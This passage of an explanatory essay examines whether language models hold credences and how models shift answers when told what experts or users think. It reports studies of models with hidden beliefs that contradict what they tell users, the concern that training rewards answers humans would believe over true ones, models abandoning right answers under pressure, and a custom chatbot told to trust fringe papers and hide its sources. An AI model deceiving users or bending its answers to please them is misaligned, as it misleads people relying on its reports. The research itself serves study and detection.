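The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names the same film director in 95 of 100 attempts, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. But the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the output is. With two possible answers, a temperature of *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*. A model that answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" about 69 per cent of the time at 0.5, 98 per cent at 0.1 and 55 per cent at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, which is usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. Even then, the frequency of an answer may not match a credence. A doctor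 who is 60 per cent confident that a drug works doesn't answer "no" to 40 patients out of 100, and Keeling and Street point out that nobody has explained why the frequency of a model's answers should reveal its credence.

The fourth method uses a probe instead of the model's answers. A probe is a small program trained to predict whether a sentence is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes classified statements of scientific fact correctly 81 to 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. They then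 added the original statements and a set of negated sentences about companies to the training data, but accuracy reached only 53 to 60 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labelled statements. It searches the activations for a pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and it penalises probabilities near 0.5. Burns's team had reported accuracy often above 80 per cent, but in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the method did no better than chance, mostly because it had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation. The penalty also means that the method's probabilities are not credences. A pair of 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incurs 0.0001, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 however unsure the model is.

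Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model thinks. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. A probe can similarly extract good probabilities from information that the model never uses as probabilities. In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether a model has a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

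### Whether the measurements agree with one another

If a model has a credence about a case, a single number should predict how it answers many different questions about that case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

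Each model was asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale and 13 asked for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises the expected score should act on the same cases in all three versions.

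Smolin and Wilder inferred one hidden number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Asking the best models once for a percentage achieved over 90 per cent of that improvement over chance. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording, and they often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was described as a bet.

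These results partly address Keeling and Street's worry about stated percentages. A strong model's stated percentage is a fairly good guide to what it would answer or decide in other ways, at least in these domains. But the test measures coherence, not calibration. A model that stated double each patient's true risk of kidney disease, and then acted consistently on that figure, would pass. Coherence also does not prevent the mismatch between a model's tone and its confidence described in the first section.

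A model's credence can also change from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Two patients could therefore ask the same assistant the same question and get noticeably different credences. An assistant that averaged over several attempts would give a steadier figure.

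### The dispute over whether models have credences

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models mean literally that models have mental states that help to explain their behaviour, as credences do in people. The best argument that models have such states is that these states would explain what models can do. For example, a model that moves through a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout accurately, plausibly has internal states that represent how likely different layouts are.

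However, statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability without any credences. Probes show that a model's activations contain information about whether sentences are true, but Keeling and Street note that this information need not work like a belief, let alone one that comes in degrees. They conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

Other sceptics think the way models are trained rules out beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan compares a basic language model to an encyclopedia. People may say that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is without meaning that it has opinions.

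Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. A model trained only to predict the next word may still do better by keeping track of what is true. For example, being able to do chemistry helps in predicting the answers at the back of a chemistry textbook. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model works this way. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the parrot argument, along with the claims that models cannot understand the world because they lack contact with it or because they rely only on memorisation and shortcuts.

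Some philosophers use a different standard, by which a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the strongest models have credences. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs could explain any behaviour, so the standard needs some idea of what a rational agent would believe. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone who thinks a credence must be a mental state can accept every result and still deny that models have credences.

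The patient doesn't have to resolve this dispute. She needs the 0.6 to be stable and to depend on the evidence about the drug, and it could meet both conditions even if the model has no mental states. Her bigger problem is that the number may be stable but estimate something other than what that evidence supports.

### What is true and what people believe

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows about things its users can't observe. Suppose developers train a model by rewarding answers that human graders judge correct. The model could learn to report what is true, as far as it can tell, or what a human would believe. Both habits produce the same answer when the graders are right, but the reward favours the second when the graders are wrong. In *The Impossibility of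 Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They describe a model that gives answers humans would evaluate as true as a natural but undesirable result of training.

The same problem arises before any human grades an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a sentence in the training text such as "AI will never surpass humans" shows only that somebody wrote it. Most of what a model has learned about the stroke drug comes from sentences in which people state conclusions. If nine in ten of those sentences say that the drug works, a model's high "credence" could be just a summary of them. An assistant that gave this credence alongside the survey of specialists would then be reporting the consensus twice.

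Probes don't solve this problem, because researchers have to train them on statements with undisputed labels. That excludes claims like "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". On the remaining statements, truth and expert opinion nearly always coincide, so a probe that appears to detect truth may have learned to detect whether a statement is "accepted by the scientific community" or "commonly believed", two of the possibilities that Levinstein and Herrmann list. Truth and expert opinion are more likely to differ on disputed questions, which are missing from the probe's training data.

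Checking for coherence doesn't show whether a model is reporting its own judgement either, because the probability that most experts accept a claim and the probability that they don't also add up to 1. Later in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed this kind of failure in practice, when unsupervised probes picked up the opinion of a character in the text instead of the truth. Smolin and Wilder's test has the same limitation, since a model that always estimated what an expert would say could pass it with perfectly coherent answers.

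There is some reason to expect models to represent truth anyway. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial world in which each subject has one correct attribute, and each training text makes two statements that tend to be true or false together. A model that can tell whether the first statement is true can better predict the second, so ordinary next-word training encourages it to track truth. But most texts in this world are true and the errors are random, so the correct attribute is also the one stated most often. Real errors are often shared, and a model trained on what American geologists wrote about continental drift in the 1940s could have learned, by the same mechanism, to treat their mistaken rejection of the theory as the truth.

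More recent methods for reading beliefs have done better but are still unreliable. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also built 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they told users. On these, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82 per cent accuracy when lies and truths were weighted equally. Part of that success came from Cooney's method of confirming the hidden beliefs, because it favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

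### Questions that nobody has answered in print

Researchers can also ask models questions whose answers aren't in their training text, so that the models have no written conclusion to repeat. In BrainBench, an early example that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, language models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one genuine and one with altered results, and had to pick the genuine one. The models were more accurate. In 2026 Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models can also predict the results of social science experiments, and Smolin and Wilder drew their experimental cases from that set of experiments.

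Success on such tests shows that a model can go beyond the sentences it has read, but not that its judgement is independent of the experts'. To pick the genuine abstract, a model has to predict what neuroscientists' methods will produce, including the effects of any fault those methods share. A model that had absorbed all of a field's assumptions would do well on every result that fits them, so the most informative cases are results that surprised the experts. Forecasts of future events are useful because nobody can have written the answer down yet, but a model that copied the experts' average forecast would still look well calibrated whenever the experts were.

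The kidney patients and the Werewolf players provide a different kind of evidence. There is no expert consensus on whether a particular player is the werewolf, so a model that gives coherent probabilities about it must be applying what it has learned to the details of the case, which is a judgement in a modest but useful sense.

An assistant that reads new hospital records is doing something similar, except that its training text is full of statements about the stroke drug. The first-order credence of 0.6 is supposed to leave those statements out, but none of the four measurement methods can show whether it does. A partial check would be to replace the drug's name in the records with an invented one and ask the model again. If the answer changed from 0.6 to 0.52, what the model had read about the drug had probably influenced the original figure.

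### Whether models can recognise fringe work

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, doubts that a model can judge a scientific literature. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing what not to read is a large part of scientific expertise. Specialists readily dismiss most fringe papers because years of conversation with colleagues have taught them whom to trust. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't write it down as rules. Models learn from text, so they miss it. They usually give mainstream answers only because the mainstream dominates the internet on technical subjects.

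To show how easily this can go wrong, the team built two custom versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, a number in quantum physics that no theory has yet explained. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts "alternative" research. They told each version to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to cite anything that would lead users back to viXra. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the custom version 1.4. The version for the fine structure constant claimed, for instance, that the constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres. The team members who weren't physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

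This demonstrates a real danger, since the process took little more than ten hours of work per topic and required no technical access to the model. But it is weak evidence that models can't recognise fringe work, because the team had told the altered versions to trust that work. The ordinary version, without such instructions, never scored below 6. A better test would give a model fringe and mainstream papers together, without saying which were which, and ask it to assess their claims.

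Some of the team's preliminary trials come closer to testing expertise. The team asked several models to write a paper on an invented discovery, in which LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the models pointed out that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a system. The models were asked only to write the paper, not to check the claim, so they may have known more than they showed. Still, a physicist given the same request would probably have objected.

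The superconductivity study by Cheng and colleagues seems to point the other way. They conclude that models can extract coherent knowledge from a literature even when individual claims are contested. However, they kept only the most-cited tenth of each year's papers, so physicists had already done much of the filtering that Collins thinks models can't do. Philosophers also disagree about whether models can, in principle, have tacit knowledge. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that models can acquire one kind, which consists of having the right internal structure. Collins and Thorne reply that the kind scientists use to decide which papers to take seriously belongs to small groups of experts who talk to one another, and that models currently have no access to it.

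If Collins is right, a model's credence on a scientific dispute is especially unreliable when fringe authors write a lot and specialists don't bother to answer them. The model's training text would contain many papers on one side and few on the other. An insider would interpret the specialists' silence as rejection, but that silence would not appear in the text.

### Training a model to separate claims from facts

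*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), proposes labelling a model's training data to distinguish "source S asserted X" from "X is true". Most ordinary text would enter as a claim, with its author and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would enter as facts.

The model would then have to explain the records. Whenever a source asserts X, the model must include "X is true" among the possible explanations and estimate its probability. Nine specialists might endorse the stroke drug because it works, or because all nine relied on the same flawed review. A model that handled this correctly would give nine copied opinions far less weight than nine independent ones. Users could also ask separately what specialists would say and whether the drug works. Bengio and colleagues state that the model could treat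 accepted theories as hypotheses and would not have to take the current scientific consensus as true.

The proposal also forbids rewarding the model for the effects of its answers, including whether users like them. This removes one incentive to say what people want to hear, though poor data or limited computing power could still make the model wrong.

So far, Bengio and colleagues have given a set of requirements but no finished method for labelling the data. They also assume that the model will apply the distinction between claims and facts to subjects where it has seen few direct measurements, which they say has yet to be tested. They claim only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a model could still have internal representations that it can't express in words.

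Some labelling decisions will be contested. A trial of the stroke drug reaches the model as a published table, which is both a set of measurements and a claim by the people who ran the trial. If the developer labels the table as fact, the model cannot treat it as possibly wrong, but labelling every trial as a claim leaves the model very little direct evidence about medicine.

Even a finished version would not normally report a first-order credence. It would take into account everything in its data, including specialists' opinions, so its answer to "Does the drug prevent strokes?" would be an all-things-considered credence. To get a credence based only on the trials and records, someone would have to remove those opinions from the data and ask again.

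## How models change their answers when told what experts think

If someone tells the assistant that nine in ten specialists accept the stroke drug, its all-things-considered credence should change but its first-order credence should not. Several teams have tested how models actually respond by asking the same question and changing only what the prompt says about other people's views. Models often shift their answers a long way towards the experts' view, even when the experts are wrong. Most of these studies are preprints, and most of the models tested are small or no longer current.

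### Endorsements from experts, beginners and other models

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line naming a person and the answer that person favoured, with no reasons. In medicine the endorser ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Each endorser backed the right answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another.

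An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the pattern most clearly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 54.3 per cent with no endorsement. The table shows how many percentage points each endorser added or removed:

| Endorser | Backing the right answer | Backing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
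| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a student endorsed the right answer, the model became less accurate, as if it treated the endorsement as evidence against that answer. (The paper's text describes this effect as near zero, but its results table gives −12.7.) When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to about 19 per cent, and it became more confident on average, with its probabilities more concentrated on a single option. Wrong endorsements from students and residents made it less confident.

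Higher rank usually meant a larger shift on the other models and subjects too, with some exceptions. On the algebra questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 29.5 per cent without an endorsement and gained 11 to 19 points when given *wrong* ones. The extra line must have changed something besides which answer the model favoured, perhaps how often it replied in the expected format.

Four of the 11 models were reasoning models, which normally write out their working before they answer, and their answers shifted about as much as those of the other models. However, the team read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so the reasoning models apparently did no reasoning before answering. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 26 per cent on MedQA without an endorsement, about what it would get by guessing among four options. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning protects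 a model from a mistaken expert.

Mammen and colleagues also found a way to weaken the effect. They measured the difference between a model's activations on correct answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style, with no job titles, then subtracted that difference while the model answered other questions. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, this brought accuracy on a second medical dataset back towards its starting level. Job titles and a professional tone therefore seem to act partly through the same internal representation, so a claim in confident technical prose may sway a model even when no expert is named.

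Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared the influence of experts on models' answers with that of friends and other language models. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Each prompt attributed a single answer to one, three, five or nine respondents, and that answer was right half the time.

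When told that nine experts endorsed a wrong answer, the models gave that answer to 36.5 per cent of the reading questions, 39.0 per cent of the reasoning questions and 63.9 per cent of the moral ones. When the endorsements came from nine other language models, the figures were 16.0, 15.5 and 38.7 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as other models. Without any endorsement, the models got 10 to 12 per cent of the reading questions wrong, so nine language models added about 5 points of error on those questions and nine experts added about 25.

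In a second experiment, a human and another language model gave the tested models opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their original answer. When the human was an expert, they changed it on about 7 per cent of the reading and reasoning questions, and more than 90 per cent of those changes were to the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, they usually chose the other language model's answer.

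Bajaj and Tiganj also recorded the probabilities Llama 3.3 70B assigned to "yes" and "no" on the reading questions. Attributing a wrong answer to nine experts typically raised the odds of that answer by a factor of about 2,900, compared with about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. If we treat these token probabilities as credences, a factor of 2,900 would be justified if the nine experts were independent and each was right 71 per cent of the time. If all nine had copied their answer from one such expert, the factor should have been about 2.4. The prompt did not indicate whether the experts had worked independently.

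The experiment measures how strongly models respond to the word "experts". Whether that response is too strong depends on how reliable the experts are. The endorsements here were no better than a coin toss, but the models had no way to detect this, and experts are usually more reliable. The results therefore don't show that the models should have ignored the experts.

### Whether changing the answer helps

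A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving up a right answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) distinguished between the two. Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt that was supposed to settle the answer. After each answer, they asked the model to reconsider under one of three conditions: with no other opinion, after being told that a second assistant had given the opposite answer, or after also being told that this assistant specialised in the subject. The "expert" was another AI system and gave no reasons for its answer.

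Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. If it then abandons a tenth of its right answers, it loses nine and must correct nine of its ten mistakes to get back to 90. In general, if a share *a* of the first answers is right, changing answers raises accuracy only when the model corrects wrong answers at more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it abandons right ones, or nine times in this example.

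These are the results when the specialist disagreed:

| Model | First answers right | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
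| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

All five models changed their wrong answers more readily than their right ones, so they weren't following the specialist blindly. Their accuracy still fell because they had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

Tang and Lin ran four newer models on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model in the study to exceed the ratio it needed, and it did so by changing only seven of 249 answers, four of them for the better.

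The effect of calling the other assistant "specialized" varied by model. The label accounted for about half of GPT-4o-mini's loss. Claude Sonnet 4 lost just as much when the other assistant was anonymous, so the contradiction itself caused its loss. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly from anonymous disagreement but had a loss when the label was added.

To better isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin gave the anonymous assistant and the specialist the same two-sentence argument, so that the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. The specialist label still made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. For the four newer models together, the increase was 2.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 3.3. In a less tightly controlled comparison, giving the specialist an argument increased changes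 by 13 to 36 points, so the models responded much more to reasons, good or bad, than to the label.

How often the models changed their answers also depended on how the prompt described the source's reliability. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8 per cent of its answers in response to a specialist, but only 1.4 per cent when the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, and 8.8 per cent when it mentioned a record of correct answers. Adjusting in this direction is sensible. Tang and Lin acknowledge that a label can be good evidence, and that how much a model should change its answers depends on how reliable such specialists are on the task.

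Tang and Lin told three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. With this instruction, the models abandoned 76 right answers, down from 171, and corrected about as many mistakes as they did without it. The instruction helped much less when the specialist gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20.2 per cent of arguments for a wrong answer with the instruction, compared with 24.7 per cent without it.

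In all three studies, the model had to choose one answer from a fixed list. It could not reply that the excerpt supports "yes" but a specialist says "no", as an assistant that states its own credence and the expert consensus separately would. A model that abandoned a right answer under these rules might have described the disagreement accurately if allowed to.

### Evidence against a unanimous answer

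In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) reversed the usual set-up by giving a model evidence against a supposed consensus. The consensus came from a single model, Qwen3-8B, answering the same medical question eight times. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set, written to test experts, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

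For each unanimous answer, the team had the model write search queries for evidence against that answer, then retrieved up to eight documents with them. They told the model that all assistants had agreed, showed it the documents and asked it the question eight more times. They instructed it to re-examine the answer but to change it only if the evidence warranted doing so. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the answers that had been wrong and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of those that had been right.

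Agreement was eight out of eight for both right and wrong answers, so a model that followed it would have kept both equally often. A model that gave in to challenges would have changed its answers after the instruction alone, but without documents the instruction overturned none of the 746 answers. Irrelevant documents overturned 1 per cent of the wrong answers. Relevant documents with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.6 per cent of the right ones, nearly the full effect. The content of the documents therefore caused most of the changes, which suggests that a model can weigh evidence separately from agreement when someone shows it the evidence and asks.

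The model may have abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones partly because it was less sure of them from the start, so that any relevant text could change its answer. Among the unanimous MedQA answers, the probability the model gave to its own wording distinguished right from wrong slightly better than the counter-evidence test did. The size of the effect also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned up to 28.3 per cent of right answers and 54.2 per cent of wrong ones.

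The percentages also make the test look more useful for correcting answers than it is. On MedQA, the counter-evidence overturned 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. By Tang and Lin's rule, the model would have had to overturn wrong answers at about 6.5 times the rate of right ones to break even, but the actual ratio was 3.3. Passing the test also added little evidence that an answer was right, since 86 wrong answers passed too. Answers that passed were right about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent of all answers before the test. Wang and colleagues use the test result, together with other signals, to decide when a system should withhold its answer and refer the question to a clinician.

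### When the user doubts the consensus

A user may instead doubt what experts accept. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) collected 135,000 single-turn responses from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions asked about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. The user's tone was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the models' free-text replies used phrases that assert the scientific consensus.

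On climate, Llama asserted the consensus almost three times as often to a strongly sceptical user as to a neutral one (a score of 0.185 against 0.066), though many people would expect models to soften their position to please a sceptic. Qwen's score rose by 0.054 and Mistral's barely changed. A worried user had almost no effect on any of the three, so the models weren't just reacting to strong feelings. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of them.

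On vaccines, Llama still asserted the facts slightly more to a sceptical user, but its rebuttal of myths weakened by 0.050 on the same scale. Qwen's answers showed no such reversal. So even for one model, the effect of a user's doubt depended on the subject and on whether the question concerned a fact or a myth, neither of which bears on whether the doubt was justified.

Llama's firmer answers on climate are a problem even though humans are in fact warming the planet, because a user's doubt is not new evidence for the claim. If it is evidence at all, it is slight evidence against it. Suppose an assistant considers 100 claims, 90 of which are true. It tells neutral users that each claim is 90 per cent likely, which is well calibrated, but it tells sceptical users that each is 99 per cent likely. Ten of the claims are still false, when 99 per cent confidence implies that only one should be.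 A sceptical user who hears one of these claims can't tell whether it is one of the 90 true ones or one of the ten false ones. An assistant with this habit would also defend a mistaken consensus most firmly to the people who had noticed the mistake.

This criticism applies only if the firmer wording expresses more confidence. An assistant may reasonably give a sceptic more reasons, or mention the consensus because she seems unaware of it, and researchers cannot tell either from added certainty by counting phrases. On a coarser scale from 0 to 3, the models' support for the consensus stayed near the maximum however sceptical the user was.

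Cheon concludes that Mistral may have held its position because it hardly registered the doubt in the prompts, so its steadiness may not reflect good judgement either. A probe of the models' activations distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical prompts every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72 per cent of the time in Mistral. In a smaller test of five-turn conversations about climate, Mistral became more assertive, while Llama's statements of fact grew weaker and its rebuttals of myths stronger.

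Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, found much less resistance. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government synthesis of climate research, and asked 19 models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The correct rating was the one the assessment's experts had given. In some prompts, the user pushed for a rating far from it, for example by saying that "multiple researchers" considered the evidence limited.

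When given only the claim, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 52.9 per cent with a neutral user and 4.3 per cent when the user cited other researchers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 31.8 to 28.3 per cent when the user cited other researchers, but it fell to 14.7 per cent when the user simply asked whether it was sure. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2 per cent with and without the appeal to researchers, but this stability is not a sign of good judgement, because it would get about the same score by always answering "high".

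Giving the models more of the assessment's text did not reliably protect them. The table shows accuracy when the user cited other researchers, as Koneru and colleagues added more text:

| Model | Claim only | Plus the evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus the experts' confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
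| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Llama and Gemma were more likely to give in to the user when given an honest account of the research gaps, perhaps because it gave them grounds for agreeing. More worryingly, the final column shows that these models still got about half of the claims wrong when given the confidence statement. That statement describes the experts' rating in standard terms, so the prompt more or less contained the answer.

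Part of this may be obedience, because every pressure prompt ended by telling the model to "rate it accordingly", and a model could do that without changing its credence. Llama may also have kept its answers in Cheon's study but changed them here because the tasks differ. Cheon asked about famous conclusions, which a model can defend in words it has read many times. Koneru and colleagues asked for a position on a scale, where a model can easily move a step or two without its reply showing the change. An assistant that reports a credence of 0.6 in the stroke drug is doing the second kind of task. If the patient mentions that her doctor finds the evidence weak and the figure drops to 0.4, she cannot tell whether the assistant has weighed her doctor's opinion or merely gone along with her.

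## Combining expert opinion with one's own reading of the evidence

In the stroke example, nine in ten specialists accept that the drug works, while the assistant's own reading of the new hospital records gave it a first-order credence of 0.6. If the assistant adopts the specialists' view and sets its own reading aside, its credence could be 0.90. Counting both as evidence could give 0.93, and averaging the two could give 0.75. The right choice depends mostly on whether the specialists have already seen what the assistant has seen.

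### Multiplying odds and averaging credences

To count both as evidence, the assistant needs a likelihood ratio for each. The records have a ratio of 1.5. The agreement is harder, because nine acceptances and one rejection could be worth anything from 2.3 to about 880, depending on how far the specialists relied on the same source. A middle figure is 9, which is correct if the majority of specialists is right about questions like this nine times out of ten, whichever way the truth lies. (It is a coincidence that nine in ten is also the share who accept the drug.)

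If the assistant starts from an even prior, the agreement brings the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. The records multiply those odds by 1.5, giving 13.5 to 1, or 0.93. If the specialists had already taken the records into account, multiplying by 1.5 would count the same patients twice, and the assistant should stay at 0.90.

Averaging 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.75, so an assistant that averaged would trust the drug less after reading records that favour it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, see this as a general defect, since an average can never exceed the highest credence that goes into it. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 0.97 confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 0.96 confident in the same dose. The colleague's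 answer should make the doctor more confident, but the average is 0.965, slightly below where she started. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. For two credences *p* and *q*, the result is

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

which comes to 0.999 for the two doctors, and to 0.93 for 0.9 and 0.6.

Averaging can also give different answers from the same opinions. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who averages it with a friend's 0.5, and then averages the result with another friend's 0.8, ends up at 0.6. If she takes the friends in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.525, and if she averages all three credences at once, she ends up at 0.533. Similarly, if an assistant averaged in each document as it found it, its credence could depend on the order in which it found them.

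Multiplying people's odds gives the wrong answer when they share a starting point other than 0.5. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California, where 80 per cent of days are sunny. If each gives Saturday a 0.8 chance of sun, none of them has learned anything beyond the climate, and their combined credence should still be 0.8. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, or 0.985, because it counts the climate three times. The remedy is to start from the shared odds and multiply only by the factor by which each person's odds differ from them.

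The same correction applies to the drug if an even prior was too generous. With a prior of 0.2, the credence would be 0.69 given the specialists' agreement alone, 0.27 given the records alone, and 0.77 given both. The assistant's first-order credence, based on the records alone, would be well below one half even though the records support the drug.

Splitting the difference is more reasonable when people have looked at the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 0.55 and 0.45. They should both move to 0.5. Suppose instead that both say 0.55, because each is 75 per cent sure that the data support a 0.6 chance of rain rather than a 0.4 chance. Their agreement should make them 90 per cent sure of that, which raises their estimate only slightly, to 0.58. Agreement from more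 colleagues could push it towards 0.6 but never past it, because the data do not support a higher chance. Similarly, agreement among specialists who have all read the same few trials can settle what the trials show, but it cannot make weak trials stronger evidence.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also shows that laypeople can sometimes use this method to resolve a dispute between experts. If one specialist's credence is 0.9 and another's, based on separate evidence, is 0.4, the combined odds from an even prior are 6 to 1, a credence of about 0.86. Someone who knew only that the experts disagreed might have treated the question as open.

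### Letting an expert's judgement replace one's own

Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, would have the assistant stop at 0.90 for a different reason. She holds that the fact that an authority believes a claim should replace a person's other reasons for or against it, not be added to them, which she calls preemption. This reason also doesn't depend on the claim's content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite.

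Zagzebski modelled her account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz held that an authority is useful because people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own assessment. He extended this to expert advice, arguing that people lose the benefit of the advice if they don't let it preempt their own assessment.

The benefit shows up in a simple calculation. Assume that the majority of specialists is right 90 per cent of the time, that the assistant's own readings point to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent:

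| Situation | How often it occurs | How often the specialists are right |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reading agrees with them | 58% | 93% |
| The assistant's reading disagrees with them | 42% | 86% |
| All questions | 100% | 90% |

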